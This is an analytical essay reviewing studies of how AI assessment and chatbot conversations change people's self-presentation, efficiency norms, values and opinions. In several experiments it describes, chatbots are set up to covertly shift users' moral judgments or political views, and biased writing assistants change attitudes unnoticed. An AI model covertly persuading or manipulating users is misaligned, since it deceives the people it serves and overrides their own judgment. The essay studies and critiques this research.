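In the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), de Bellis concludes that "we become what we believe AI wants to see: analytical, rule-compliant, predictable." The studies show that people present themselves as having these traits, but not that they acquire them.

The best evidence on whether AI assessment changes how people see themselves comes from participants who described themselves to both kinds of assessor. They averaged 6.00 for analytical approach under AI assessment and 5.52 under human assessment. The size of the change was about the same whichever assessor came first. If AI assessment had altered how participants saw themselves, those who had the AI first should have changed less when they switched to a human. A comparison group who described themselves without an assessor scored 5.42. People therefore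 exaggerate a little for a human and more for an AI, as expected if they are trying to impress.

In a separate sample representative of the US population, the effect of the type of assessor on how people presented themselves didn't vary significantly with how much they used AI in daily life. If heavy users had internalized an analytical ideal, they should have presented themselves analytically to everyone, so the effect should have been smaller for them. The effect did seem stronger among unemployed people and weaker among retired people, though this pattern was statistically marginal. It would also fit people presenting themselves strategically, since unemployed people have more to gain from impressing an assessor.

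Klesse, quoted by Rotterdam School of Management, says that candidates give "a skewed picture of who they really are". The picture can only be skewed if the candidates themselves have stayed much the same.

This is only weak evidence against internalization in the long run, because participants met an AI assessor once or twice, for a few minutes, which is too little time to form a habit. A student whose essays an AI has marked since the age of eleven has had years to form one. The University of St.Gallen leaves open whether years of adjusting to AI assessment would affect individuality or emotional intelligence.

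These results also don't establish the claim about efficiency, because a person can be analytical and very slow. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) come closer to testing that claim in *When an AI Judges Your Work*. They paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs, telling some that ChatGPT would judge the captions and others that a graduate student would. In both groups, a caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph earned a dollar.

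Workers judged by ChatGPT wrote longer captions (an average of 251 characters, against 229) in less time (85 seconds, against 94). For a given length, their captions were worse by 12 to 21% of a standard deviation, whether doctoral students or a language model graded them. These workers were also nearly twice as likely to use outside help, which Almog and colleagues detected mainly by checking for pasted text. The experiment lasted about 75 minutes, and the researchers did not check how the workers wrote afterwards.

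Almog and colleagues ran their experiment in November 2024, and the effects may depend on what people thought of AI at the time. Someone who has since confided in a chatbot after a divorce may no longer believe AI ignores feelings.

### How an adjustment could become a habit

In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), published before chatbots were in wide use, the legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger give an account of the later steps. They reverse the Turing test, which is meant to show whether a machine can pass for a human, and ask when people behave like simple machines.

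One of Frischmann and Selinger's main examples is the online contract, where people click "I agree" without reading the terms. Each click is reasonable, because the terms are long and the person can't negotiate them. But someone who does this repeatedly gets a lot of practice in responding to a prompt without thinking. Frischmann and Selinger also worry about what they call techno-social engineering creep, in which people accept each new convenience because it seems worth having by itself, and never assess the combined effect on their lives.

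The example of online contracts makes it plausible that a well-designed screen can turn a sensible adjustment, clicking "I agree" without reading, into a habit. It doesn't show that people internalize a norm, since hardly anyone who does this thinks people ought to sign contracts unread.

In a 2026 paper in *AI & Society*, Selcen Ozturkcan and colleagues propose a more social mechanism, in which people and robots influence each other and each becomes more like the other. They call the result "robotoid humanness". In the University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots*, Ozturkcan explains that customers would internalize their exchanges with a service robot through repetition. People tend to imitate whoever they are talking to, often without noticing, and they may do the same with a robot.

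The paper is entirely theoretical, as Nield (2026) points out in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*. It proposes a hypothesis about habit and internalization but has no data on either. The University of Birmingham nevertheless announced the hypothesis as something the researchers had "found".

The hypothesis rests on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and revises its picture of the world and itself when those predictions fail. Nautilus' *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (2026) outlines the argument. Other people disagree with us and surprise us, which gives us reasons to reconsider who we are. Developers design AI systems to be agreeable and predictable, so a person who gets much of their feedback from them has fewer reasons to revise their self-image. Ozturkcan and colleagues expect the effect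 to be stronger where algorithms anticipate what people want, where AI writes their emails and dating profiles, and where a chatbot's affirmation feels like a relationship.

Inci Toral-Manson, who co-wrote the paper, gives three early signs: people change how they speak to voice assistants, they tailor job applications to screening software, and writers avoid certain words so that readers won't take them for a chatbot. The first two are the kind of adjustment that Goergen and colleagues measured, but in the third, people are trying to sound less like machines.

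The two accounts lead to different predictions. Toral-Manson expects little effect on someone who asks a chatbot twenty questions a day about train times, and more on someone who tells it every night how their day went. Frischmann and Selinger's example suggests that brief, impersonal exchanges can also train people if there are enough of them. A researcher could test these predictions by comparing the two kinds of user.

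It's also unclear why imitating AI systems would make people more efficient. Ozturkcan and colleagues expect the most humanlike systems to have the strongest effects, and propose testing whether people become clearer, more consistent and more predictable over repeated conversations. But someone who imitated a warm, wordy chatbot might become warmer and wordier instead.

### What designers and young adults report

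Two studies published in 2026 asked people who use AI regularly about efficiency in their own work and lives. *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (Cha, Wieczorek and Wong, 2026) is based on online workshops with 15 user experience designers and researchers working in the United States, Canada and South Korea, and on individual interviews with 14 of them.

The participants consistently said they used AI mainly for efficiency and productivity, and one said it made them ten times better. But they found efficiency hard to measure and saw drawbacks in it. Some lost time repeating prompts and correcting errors. A design intern asked which "muscles" she was no longer using. One designer, who had automated much of his own work, feared that he was losing his core skills and that his managers might find him easy to replace.

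Participants in the study weighed efficiency against skill, autonomy and job security, so they hadn't simply adopted it as their own standard. The study had only fifteen participants, some recruited through the researchers' professional contacts, so it can't show how common this is. Cha and colleagues also have no record of what the designers cared about before they used AI, and the workshops were about work, so they reveal little about the designers' lives outside it.

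For *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) conducted an online survey about chatbot use beyond work. The 290 respondents were people in the United States, aged 18 to 25, who used chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter (74 people) agreed that they were dependent on AI. The typical person in this group used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the rest.

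Many of the participants' answers describe habits. One person couldn't start a project without brainstorming with AI, and another felt a need to consult a chatbot before making any decision. People also sought efficiency in their private lives. One participant let ChatGPT choose exercise and skincare routines to avoid spending time on research, and another knew someone who had asked AI for a daily routine for their children, including bedtimes.

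But using AI habitually is different from acting like one. The participant with the skincare routine saved time by accepting a good-enough answer, which is efficient but the opposite of optimizing. People who called themselves dependent agreed more strongly that they used chatbots to make life easier, but someone can want an easier life without thinking that every hour should produce something.

The answer that comes closest to showing internalization is from a programmer who used to write code and now mostly reviews what a chatbot has written. This person wrote that spending hours on a problem without help "has a low return on investment", which applies a standard of efficiency to one's own thinking. But the comment was about programming, where employers reward speed, and the programmer attributed the pressure to move faster to "the world", not to the chatbot.

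Milton and colleagues acknowledge that their sample doesn't represent young adults in general, that they relied on self-reports, and that short written answers give less detail than interviews. They also questioned each person only once, so they can't tell whether using AI made people care about efficiency or whether people who already cared about it used AI more.

### Machines or markets

Nautilus mentions Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times* (1936) as an early comedy about mechanical behaviour. In it, a factory worker keeps twisting every bolt he sees after he leaves the assembly line. This is a good illustration of how a habit learned at a machine can continue away from it, although the line moves as fast as it does because the boss has ordered it to.

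The rival explanation is that the norm comes from employers, markets and older ideals of productivity, and AI only passes it on. In 1748, Benjamin Franklin told a young tradesman that time is money. Under Frederick Taylor's scientific management in the early twentieth century, observers timed workers' movements to find the fastest way to do each job. If people now judge their afternoons by output, they may have learned to do so from school, work or their parents.

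The designers' accounts support this explanation. Managers made most of the decisions to adopt AI, and several participants doubted that the tools met any real need. A consultant said they had to push colleagues who objected to AI on ethical grounds to use it. One researcher predicted that people who don't use AI will lose their jobs to those who do. A designer under this kind of pressure could use AI to work faster without valuing speed for its own sake.

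Economic pressure can't explain everything. In the caption experiment, the dollar bonus was the same in both groups, and Goergen and colleagues' applicants were competing for the same places whoever assessed them. Only the assessor differed, yet people behaved differently, so beliefs about machines affect behaviour even when the reward stays constant. These studies show that people adjust their behaviour, but they leave open where a lasting standard would come from.

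The two explanations can also work together. Taylor timed work in factories, but an AI assistant can apply the same thinking to an exercise routine or a child's bedtime, which no employer times. Even if AI didn't create the norm of efficiency, it could bring that norm into new parts of life. But a parent whose job leaves little time might have made a strict timetable on paper without AI.

### A study that could separate them

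An experiment reviewed by Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* suggests how to design a better test. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The partner was either a human or a bot, and the researchers sometimes misinformed participants about which it was. This let them separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of believing that the partner was a machine. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost that advantage when participants knew they were playing a bot.

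Shirado and colleagues had pairs of people steer robotic vehicles remotely, with varying amounts of automatic braking and steering. They then switched the assistance off and kept recording how often the drivers gave way to each other. Yasseri and colleagues note that this revealed effects on reciprocity that researchers would have missed if they had measured only how well people drove.

A study of efficiency could borrow from both. Researchers would recruit people who don't yet use a planning assistant and randomly divide them into three groups. An AI would help one group plan their errands and free time, a human coach would pass on the same kind of suggestions to another, and the third would get no help. Within each group, half would receive a bonus for every task they finished and half a flat fee. After six months, the help and the bonuses would stop. A month later, the researchers would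 contact participants at random moments over several weekends and ask what they were doing and whether they felt they were wasting time. They could also offer everyone a free day out, with or without a schedule.

The possible results would point to different causes:

- If economic reward supplies the norm, people who had earned bonuses would still judge their weekends by output, whoever had helped them plan. AI users on a flat fee would look like people who had no help.
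- If AI supplies it, AI users would show the effect even on a flat fee, and more strongly than people with a human coach.
- If AI spreads an existing pressure, the effect would be largest among AI users who had earned bonuses.
- If people with a coach and people with an AI changed equally, the planning itself would be responsible, and it wouldn't matter much that a machine did it.

Six months of small bonuses only roughly imitate the incentives of a career, and everyone in the study would have grown up with ideas about productivity. The experiment could show whether AI adds to the norm, but not where the norm came from. Repeating it with retired people would help, because no employer rewards them for being quick. Researchers could also study a company that introduces AI tools to some teams earlier than others while keeping everyone's targets the same.

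Giving participants a values questionnaire before and after would also be worthwhile, since none of the studies of assessment or efficiency described here did so. In their experiment, Rahman and colleagues found a rise in self-enhancement after chatbot use, but self-enhancement is broader than efficiency.

### Evidence against the claim

People can use AI to save time on chores because they want to spend that time without trying to be efficient. For example, a man might let an assistant fill in his expenses so that he can lie in the garden. If most people use AI like this, it might leave them freer from machine-like norms than before. To find out, researchers would have to record what people do with the time they save and whether they feel a need to account for it. Neither Cha and colleagues nor Milton and colleagues did so.

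Both studies contain evidence that people notice what efficiency leaves out. One senior designer complained that her colleagues now treat an AI's answer as a shortcut and no longer argue about the design. She thought these arguments were worth the time they took. She also wanted to keep working with human content designers, even though a language model could do some of their writing. One of the young adults hated receiving messages that an acquaintance had written with a chatbot, and wanted "an actual human response".

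The young adults' unhappiness about their own habits is also evidence against the idea that they have internalized a norm of efficiency. Some who called themselves dependent worried that they were learning less, that their skills were fading, or that their abilities had never been real. One was getting better grades with less work, which is very efficient, but regretted having learned less. People who feel bad about this are still judging themselves by an older standard, that a person should be able to think a problem through alone.

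However, the questionnaire asked about dependence, which invites self-criticism. It also probably missed the people most relevant to the claim, because someone who had fully adopted efficiency as a standard would see nothing wrong with always asking a chatbot first, and might well have answered that they weren't dependent.

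## Whether conversations with AI change what people value

Several research groups have measured people's values, moral judgments or political opinions before and after a conversation with a chatbot. They found changes, but most were limited to a single question or faded quickly. Only one of the experiments described here used a questionnaire about participants' values.

### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

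In that experiment, Rahman and colleagues asked 200 US adults to give advice on three dilemmas posted on Reddit, each involving a conflict between someone's own interests and their obligations to others. One person had been offered a better-paid, more senior job in another city, but their partner liked their current city. An 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. A 23-year-old who paid half the household rent and provided most of a disabled sibling's care had signed a lease on a home two hours away.

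The session had three phases. In each, participants read one of the dilemmas, wrote at least 30 words of advice and then rated 19 of the 57 portraits in the PVQ-RR, a different set each time. The researchers had first checked with a separate group of 100 people that the three sets gave similar results for the four groups of values.

The first and third phases were the same for all participants and involved no AI. In the second phase, 150 people discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 people each). The chatbot's instructions described it as a "thinking partner", named no values and barred it from recommending an action. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma, and they couldn't reply to it.

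The main outcome was the score for personal versus social focus, where zero means equal weight and negative scores mean a more social focus. All four groups began with negative averages, between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversation, the three chatbot groups had positive averages, meaning a more personal focus. Compared with the people who only read, their scores rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT (0.51 standard deviations), 0.38 with Claude (0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (0.37). Shifts of this size would move an average person past roughly 64 to 70% of the people who had not yet used a chatbot. They are about as large as the effects in experiments designed to change people's values.

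Self-enhancement accounted for most of the shift, rising 0.54 to 0.59 points as participants reported caring more about success and power. The adjusted score for self-transcendence, which includes concern for others, fell mainly because participants gave higher ratings overall and the adjustment subtracts each person's average. Their unadjusted ratings for concern for others hardly changed.

One task later, the chatbot groups differed from the readers by only −0.06 to +0.08 points. The chatbot groups' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points but were still above their starting level. The readers' scores had risen by 0.11 points, which accounted for about a third of the narrowing. Perhaps advising several people torn between their own interests and their families' makes anyone a little more sympathetic to personal interests.

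It's also uncertain how much of the effect is due to AI. The chatbot groups spent about four minutes longer on the second phase than the readers, and they had to think of things to say. No group discussed the dilemma with another person, though ten minutes with a thoughtful colleague might have had the same effect.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that the direction of the shift comes from values the three models share. Other studies give this some support. According to *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), the value profiles of language models cluster at the edge of the human range and vary less than those of any human population. In *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), which also used dilemmas from Reddit, models consistently put exploration and growth above benevolence and connection. But exploration and growth sound closer to openness to change than to self-enhancement, which shifted the most.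 Rahman and colleagues also base this explanation on earlier tests of models, not on the values that came up in these conversations.

### What the shift says about efficiency and optimization

The experiment gives little support to the claim that people adopt machine-like norms. Its measure of self-enhancement combined achievement, power over people and power over resources, with one portrait for each in every phase. The researchers analysed the three only as a group, so participants may have come to care more about accomplishing things, or just more about money. Achievement is the Schwartz value closest to a norm of productivity, but it would be unsurprising if people who had just discussed a better-paid job cared more about money. Participants were also advising strangers, and no one asked them how they judged their own use of time.

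Participants who had talked to ChatGPT also wrote advice that covered a narrower range of ideas, a smaller result that is relevant to Nguyen's worry that explicit values narrow people's attention. Advice from those who had used Claude or Gemini narrowed too, but by amounts that could be due to chance. By the third phase, the narrowing had also disappeared.

A temporary shift can still matter if someone makes a decision before it fades. A woman who discusses a job offer with a chatbot and then answers the employer straight away may value success more when she replies than she will that evening. Whether this would change her answer is unknown, because Rahman and colleagues did not record which side of each dilemma the participants' advice favoured.

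### A chatbot with instructions to change moral judgments

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot meant to influence people. Fifty-three young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong read eight short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. They rated each act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same act again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts a third time.

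For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the participant's rating without saying so. It pushed for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. For the other four acts, it discussed something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. The table shows the average ratings.

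| Conversation | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot pushed for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated topic | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot changed people's judgments in both directions and that the effect lasted for at least two weeks. They also say the effect grew stronger, but the differences between the second and third ratings were small enough to be due to chance.

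The sample is small, particularly for strictness, since only 26 returning participants had rated any of the relevant acts below 5. Small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. It helps that the same people took part in both kinds of conversation, because differences between individuals then matter less. But the researchers chose acts that people consider moderately wrong, to leave room for movement in both directions, so the chatbot might have had less success with acts that nearly everyone condemns.

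A more serious problem is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a student would usually rate a husband's rudeness to his wife at 6.5, but gives it an 8 because she has just argued with her brother. Her next rating will probably be lower, whoever she talks to in between. Teng and colleagues separated high ratings from low ones for the acts that the chatbot discussed, but combined them for the comparison acts, where falls in high ratings and rises in low ones would cancel out. The flat line in the last row of the table therefore doesn't show that ratings remain stable without a conversation.

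They addressed this by dividing the comparison acts at 5 as well and repeating the analysis. Immediately after the conversation, ratings had changed in both directions, but only for acts the chatbot had discussed. This is reasonable evidence for an immediate effect, though the result for leniency only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045).

The answer is less convincing for the two-week effect. Participants can probably remember their ratings after five minutes, which would keep untreated ratings steady, but probably not after two weeks. By then, the high ratings of the comparison acts had fallen, although no chatbot had discussed them. The ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed the same over that period, which Teng and colleagues take to mean that the persuasion lasted. But if untreated ratings also fall within two weeks, some of the drop from 7.48 to 6.81 would have happened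 anyway. Comparing the first and third ratings of high-rated acts with and without persuasion would show how much, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

Another weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, except when their rating was exactly 5. An impartial discussion might have had the same effect, because people often become less extreme after hearing both sides. People who chatted about cats had no such chance to reconsider. A better test would have the chatbot push some high ratings higher, and would include a group who discussed the same acts with a neutral chatbot.

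Participants in the study judged particular acts, although its title refers to moral values. Someone who becomes more forgiving of one manager may value fairness as much as before. The chatbot didn't try to change participants' views on how much to punish the wrongdoers, and these views changed little and inconsistently. A change in participants' underlying values would probably have affected those views too.

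### Covert arguments and open ones

The longest of these experiments, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

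Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a question with two possible answers, these changes were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of chatbots, because outside an experiment no one has to finish an argument with a chatbot.

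This is reassuring about covert persuasion on a single policy, but less so about persuasion on how to live. A chatbot can only argue about a tax when its user mentions something related, and someone who mostly asks for recipes may rarely do that. The woman described earlier, whose assistant plans her errands and weekends, consults it every day about how to spend her time. If the assistant favoured productivity, it would have far more opportunities to influence her.

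The contrast between open and covert persuasion also matches a finding in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025). Models explicitly instructed to argue for one side changed people's political positions, but ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

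Rahman and colleagues' result seems compatible with this, even though their chatbots had no side to argue for and people's priorities still shifted. A person can give success more weight for ten minutes without changing their position on anything, and the dilemmas concerned strangers, about whom participants had no settled opinion to defend.

People may be easier to persuade when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of taste, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed in advance, so they saw no point in trying to change it.

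If Tomaino is right, the man whose chatbot told him that he really cared about growth is less likely to say "it isn't growth exactly" to a chatbot than to a friend. Whether that description fits his values depends on whether he questions it.

Open persuasion by AI can also affect what people do. In the last of four experiments in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on behaviour.

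Advice seems to have less effect. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were entered in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers. Neither kind of advice changed how much people chose to give. Together with the donation experiment, this suggests that the AI's goal matters more than whether people talk to it, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

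### Writing assistants and influence that people don't notice

AI can also persuade people while they are writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people who used the biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI. In a survey afterwards, they were also significantly more likely to say they held that opinion.

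The experiment used an early model and one fairly mild topic. A follow-up paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026), reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing in schools and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Rahman and colleagues, reviewing this work, note that the interactive assistant changed attitudes more than simply reading the same suggestions did.

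A possible reason is that people infer what they think partly from what they have said. Someone who accepts an AI's suggestion that "social media keeps families close" has written it under her own name, and may later remember it as her view. Rahman and colleagues found signs that people do adopt a chatbot's words. Participants couldn't paste anything into their advice, yet it resembled their own chatbot's messages more closely than messages from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. But participants who borrowed more did not show larger shifts in their values, so borrowed words do not explain the shift in that study.

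A 2024 version of the follow-up, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues' *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found that most participants didn't notice the bias in the suggestions, and that telling them about it barely helped. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the change in attitudes. This surprised Williams-Ceci, because both methods had worked against misinformation in earlier research. Brief teaching about AI may work better than a warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that it offers some protection, though the study tested political persuasion rather than autocomplete.

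The evidence that people fail to notice influence is weaker in the other experiments. Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice it from the fact that they found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one equally likeable and convincing. But participants could have liked the persuasive chatbot while recognizing that it was meant to persuade them. Asking them what they thought the chatbot was meant to do would have been more informative.

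In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their chatbot on seven measures, including trust, likeability and the quality of its answers. These ratings did not reliably predict whose values shifted, so a developer who relied on user satisfaction to detect this kind of influence would probably miss it.

### How long the effects last

Studies vary greatly in what they measured and how long they waited before the last measurement. The shift in priorities that Rahman and colleagues found had mostly disappeared after one further task, which took about six minutes. Changes of opinion last longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations made people less confident in their political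 beliefs for up to 21 days, but an AI instructed to strengthen those beliefs did not make people more confident.

The changes in opinion outlasted the changes in values, even though psychologists consider values the more stable of the two. This is because the experiments changed different things. A person who hears a good argument about housing policy gains a reason that she can remember when someone asks about housing a month later. A ten-minute conversation about salary and seniority brings success to mind without giving her a new reason to value it, and the next dilemma brings something else to mind. Rahman and colleagues explain the fading in much the same way, drawing on research into how recently activated ideas affect judgment until other thoughts replace them.

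If this is correct, a conversation should change someone's priorities for longer when it gives reasons for holding a value. Research without AI provides some evidence for this. *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, by Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, which Rahman and colleagues cite, reports an experiment in which participants did a single 30-minute exercise to convince themselves to care about others. Effects were still detectable four weeks later. A chatbot could easily lead a user through such an exercise to make them kinder or more productive.

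### A common shift without convergence

Many people worry that AI will make its users more alike. A common shift is not enough for that. Suppose three people score −1, 0 and 1 for personal focus, and a conversation adds 0.4 to each score. They now have −0.6, 0.4 and 1.4, and are exactly as far apart as before. In general, if everyone moves by the same amount $c$, the difference between any two people $i$ and $j$ stays the same:

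$$(x_i+c)-(x_j+c)=x_i-x_j.$$

People converge if those who are further from some common point $t$ move further towards it. If each person covers a fraction $k$ of the distance to $t$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, the difference between them shrinks:

$$\bigl(x_i+k(t-x_i)\bigr)-\bigl(x_j+k(t-x_j)\bigr)=(1-k)(x_i-x_j).$$

With $t=1$ and $k=0.4$, the same three people would end at −0.2, 0.4 and 1, and the distance between the outer two would fall from 2 to 1.2.

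Rahman and colleagues found something like the first pattern. Average priorities moved in nearly the same direction with all three chatbots, but neither participants' rankings of the four groups of values nor their advice became more similar. The chatbots' replies closely resembled one another from one participant to the next, yet in a map of how similar the texts were in meaning, the dilemma explained 81% of the variation and the choice of chatbot or fixed text explained 0.6%.

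In the third phase, chatbot users did become more alike in one respect. They came to differ less from one another than readers did in how far they rated their favourite values above the rest. They still disagreed just as much about which values came first. With only 50 people in each group, the study could also have missed moderate convergence.

*LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics* (Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha, 2025; presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in 2026) found a change closer to the second pattern. The study involved 465 people in India and the United States. Participants wrote comments on online threads about same-sex marriage or Islam, and GPT-4 rewrote the comments to make them constructive. The researchers then used Schwartz's categories to compare the values expressed in 336 pairs of original and rewritten comments.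 GPT-4 labelled the values first, and two of the researchers checked all the labels.

The rewritten comments put more weight on universalism (concern for equality and the welfare of all people) and benevolence (concern for the welfare of those close to oneself), and less on security, conformity and tradition. The table gives each value's share of all passages that expressed a value.

| Value | All comments, original | All comments, rewritten | Opponents of same-sex marriage, original | Opponents of same-sex marriage, rewritten |
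|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 29.6% | 42.7% | 16.9% | 44.5% |
| Benevolence | 12.1% | 21.2% | 8.0% | 22.7% |
| Security | 18.2% | 10.6% | 14.4% | 3.1% |
| Conformity | 6.3% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 3.1% |
| Tradition | 10.0% | 5.0% | 29.9% | 9.4% |

Comments by supporters of same-sex marriage changed much less, and only benevolence rose significantly. GPT-4 moved the opponents' comments towards values that the supporters were already expressing. When the values in a comment by an opponent of same-sex marriage or Islam changed, the stance also became more neutral or supportive in 91% of cases, even though the researchers had told GPT-4 the writer's stance. One Indian participant wrote that gay marriage would harm the country's culture and heritage, and the rewritten version said it "wouldn't necessarily impact India's culture or heritage".

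These results depend partly on the task. The instructions defined constructive comments as respectful and balanced, so a model that follows them will soften a hostile remark about Muslims. But the instructions didn't ask the model to change the commenter's position. The effect also doesn't seem to come from one particular prompt, because 51 of the participants chose or wrote their own rewriting instructions.

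The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Shahid and colleagues examined text that a model had written for people, while Rahman and colleagues examined people's ratings and the advice they wrote themselves. Text written by a model directly reflects the model's preferences, but people who only discuss a question with it each take different points from a different conversation and combine them with what they already thought.

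*Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and by language models in 195 *New York Times* debates. Within a debate, 65.3% of people's main arguments appeared only once, compared with 3.4% of the models' main arguments. If everyone let a chatbot draft their contribution, public debate would lose most of its unusual arguments, even if no one's values had changed.

GPT-4's rewriting raised self-transcendence, while conversations about personal dilemmas raised self-enhancement, which is on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle. AI may therefore push people towards different values in different tasks. A model that helps someone reply to a hostile thread may stress tolerance, while one that helps her consider a job offer may lead her to think about her career.

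Readers can also recognize when a text doesn't represent them. Shahid and colleagues showed other participants the original and rewritten versions of comments by people who shared their stance, without saying which was which. Among Americans who supported same-sex marriage, 68.4% of choices favoured the rewritten version as closer to their own values. Among those who opposed it, 56.9% of choices favoured the original. The opponents' values had therefore not shifted to match the rewritten text, though they were reading someone else's comment. Jakesch and colleagues' results suggest that people who publish an altered comment as their own might be more affected.

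### Which kinds of value change the experiments found

The experiments support some of the five senses of "AI changed her values" much better than others.

- *Strategic behaviour.* None of these studies tested directly whether people were only saying what they thought the chatbot or the researchers wanted. It is an unlikely explanation for Rahman and colleagues' result, because participants believed the study was about giving advice and assessing AI. It is more plausible for Teng and colleagues' immediate effect, since participants rated the same act twice with an argument in between.
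- *A changed verdict on one case.* The evidence here is strong. Conversations with an AI that argues for a side change political opinions, and biased writing assistants do so too. Teng and colleagues' immediate result suggests that the same is true of moral judgments.
- *A temporary shift of priorities.* Rahman and colleagues provide good evidence from a single study, with three chatbots and a comparison group. Other researchers would need to repeat it with people's own dilemmas, and with a human partner as a comparison.
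- *A durable change of values.* No experiment described here demonstrates one. Teng and colleagues followed people for two weeks but asked about particular acts, while Rahman and colleagues measured values but stopped within the hour.
- *A change in a society's norms.* Shahid and colleagues show how this could begin. If AI rewrites many people's comments, readers may come to believe that hardly anyone still cares about tradition, and keep quiet about it themselves. But the researchers studied individual comments, not whole populations.

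The longest of these experiments, by Velez and colleagues, lasted eight weeks and concerned opinions on one economic policy. Rahman and colleagues recommend longer studies of values too, because with repeated use the shift could weaken as people grow familiar with the chatbot, recur each time, or accumulate.

Even if the shift never accumulated, it could affect how someone lives. Suppose the woman's concern for achievement rises each Friday while she plans her weekend with the assistant, then fades by bedtime. A questionnaire on Wednesday would show no change in her values, but she would have planned every weekend while achievement mattered more to her than usual. To detect this, researchers would need to question her before and just after she uses the assistant, and keep a copy of the plan.

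## How AI changes the way people understand themselves

If the woman with the planning assistant came to think of rest as recharging a battery, she might live differently even though her values stayed the same. She would have a reason to get up once she felt fresh, which she wouldn't have if she were simply enjoying the garden.

### How a description can change the person it describes

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in his essay *Self-Interpreting Animals* (1985) that what people feel depends partly on how they interpret it. Suppose a man has felt low since his brother bought a house, and blames tiredness. A friend suggests that he is envious, and he sees that she is right. This changes the feeling as well as his name for it. He may be ashamed of it, ring his brother to make up for it, and recognize it when it comes back.

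Taylor didn't think that accepting a description always makes it true. The man might really be missing his brother, in which case the word "envy" would distort his feeling. On this view, a chatbot's description of someone can be wrong even if that person has begun to live by it.

The philosopher Ian Hacking described a "looping effect" in which people learn how experts have classified them and change in response, and the experts then have to revise the classification. His best-known example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and according to Hacking's essay *Making Up People* (2006), patients at first had two or three personalities but within a decade had an average of 17. The patients had learned what people with the condition were supposed to be like, and weren't necessarily pretending.

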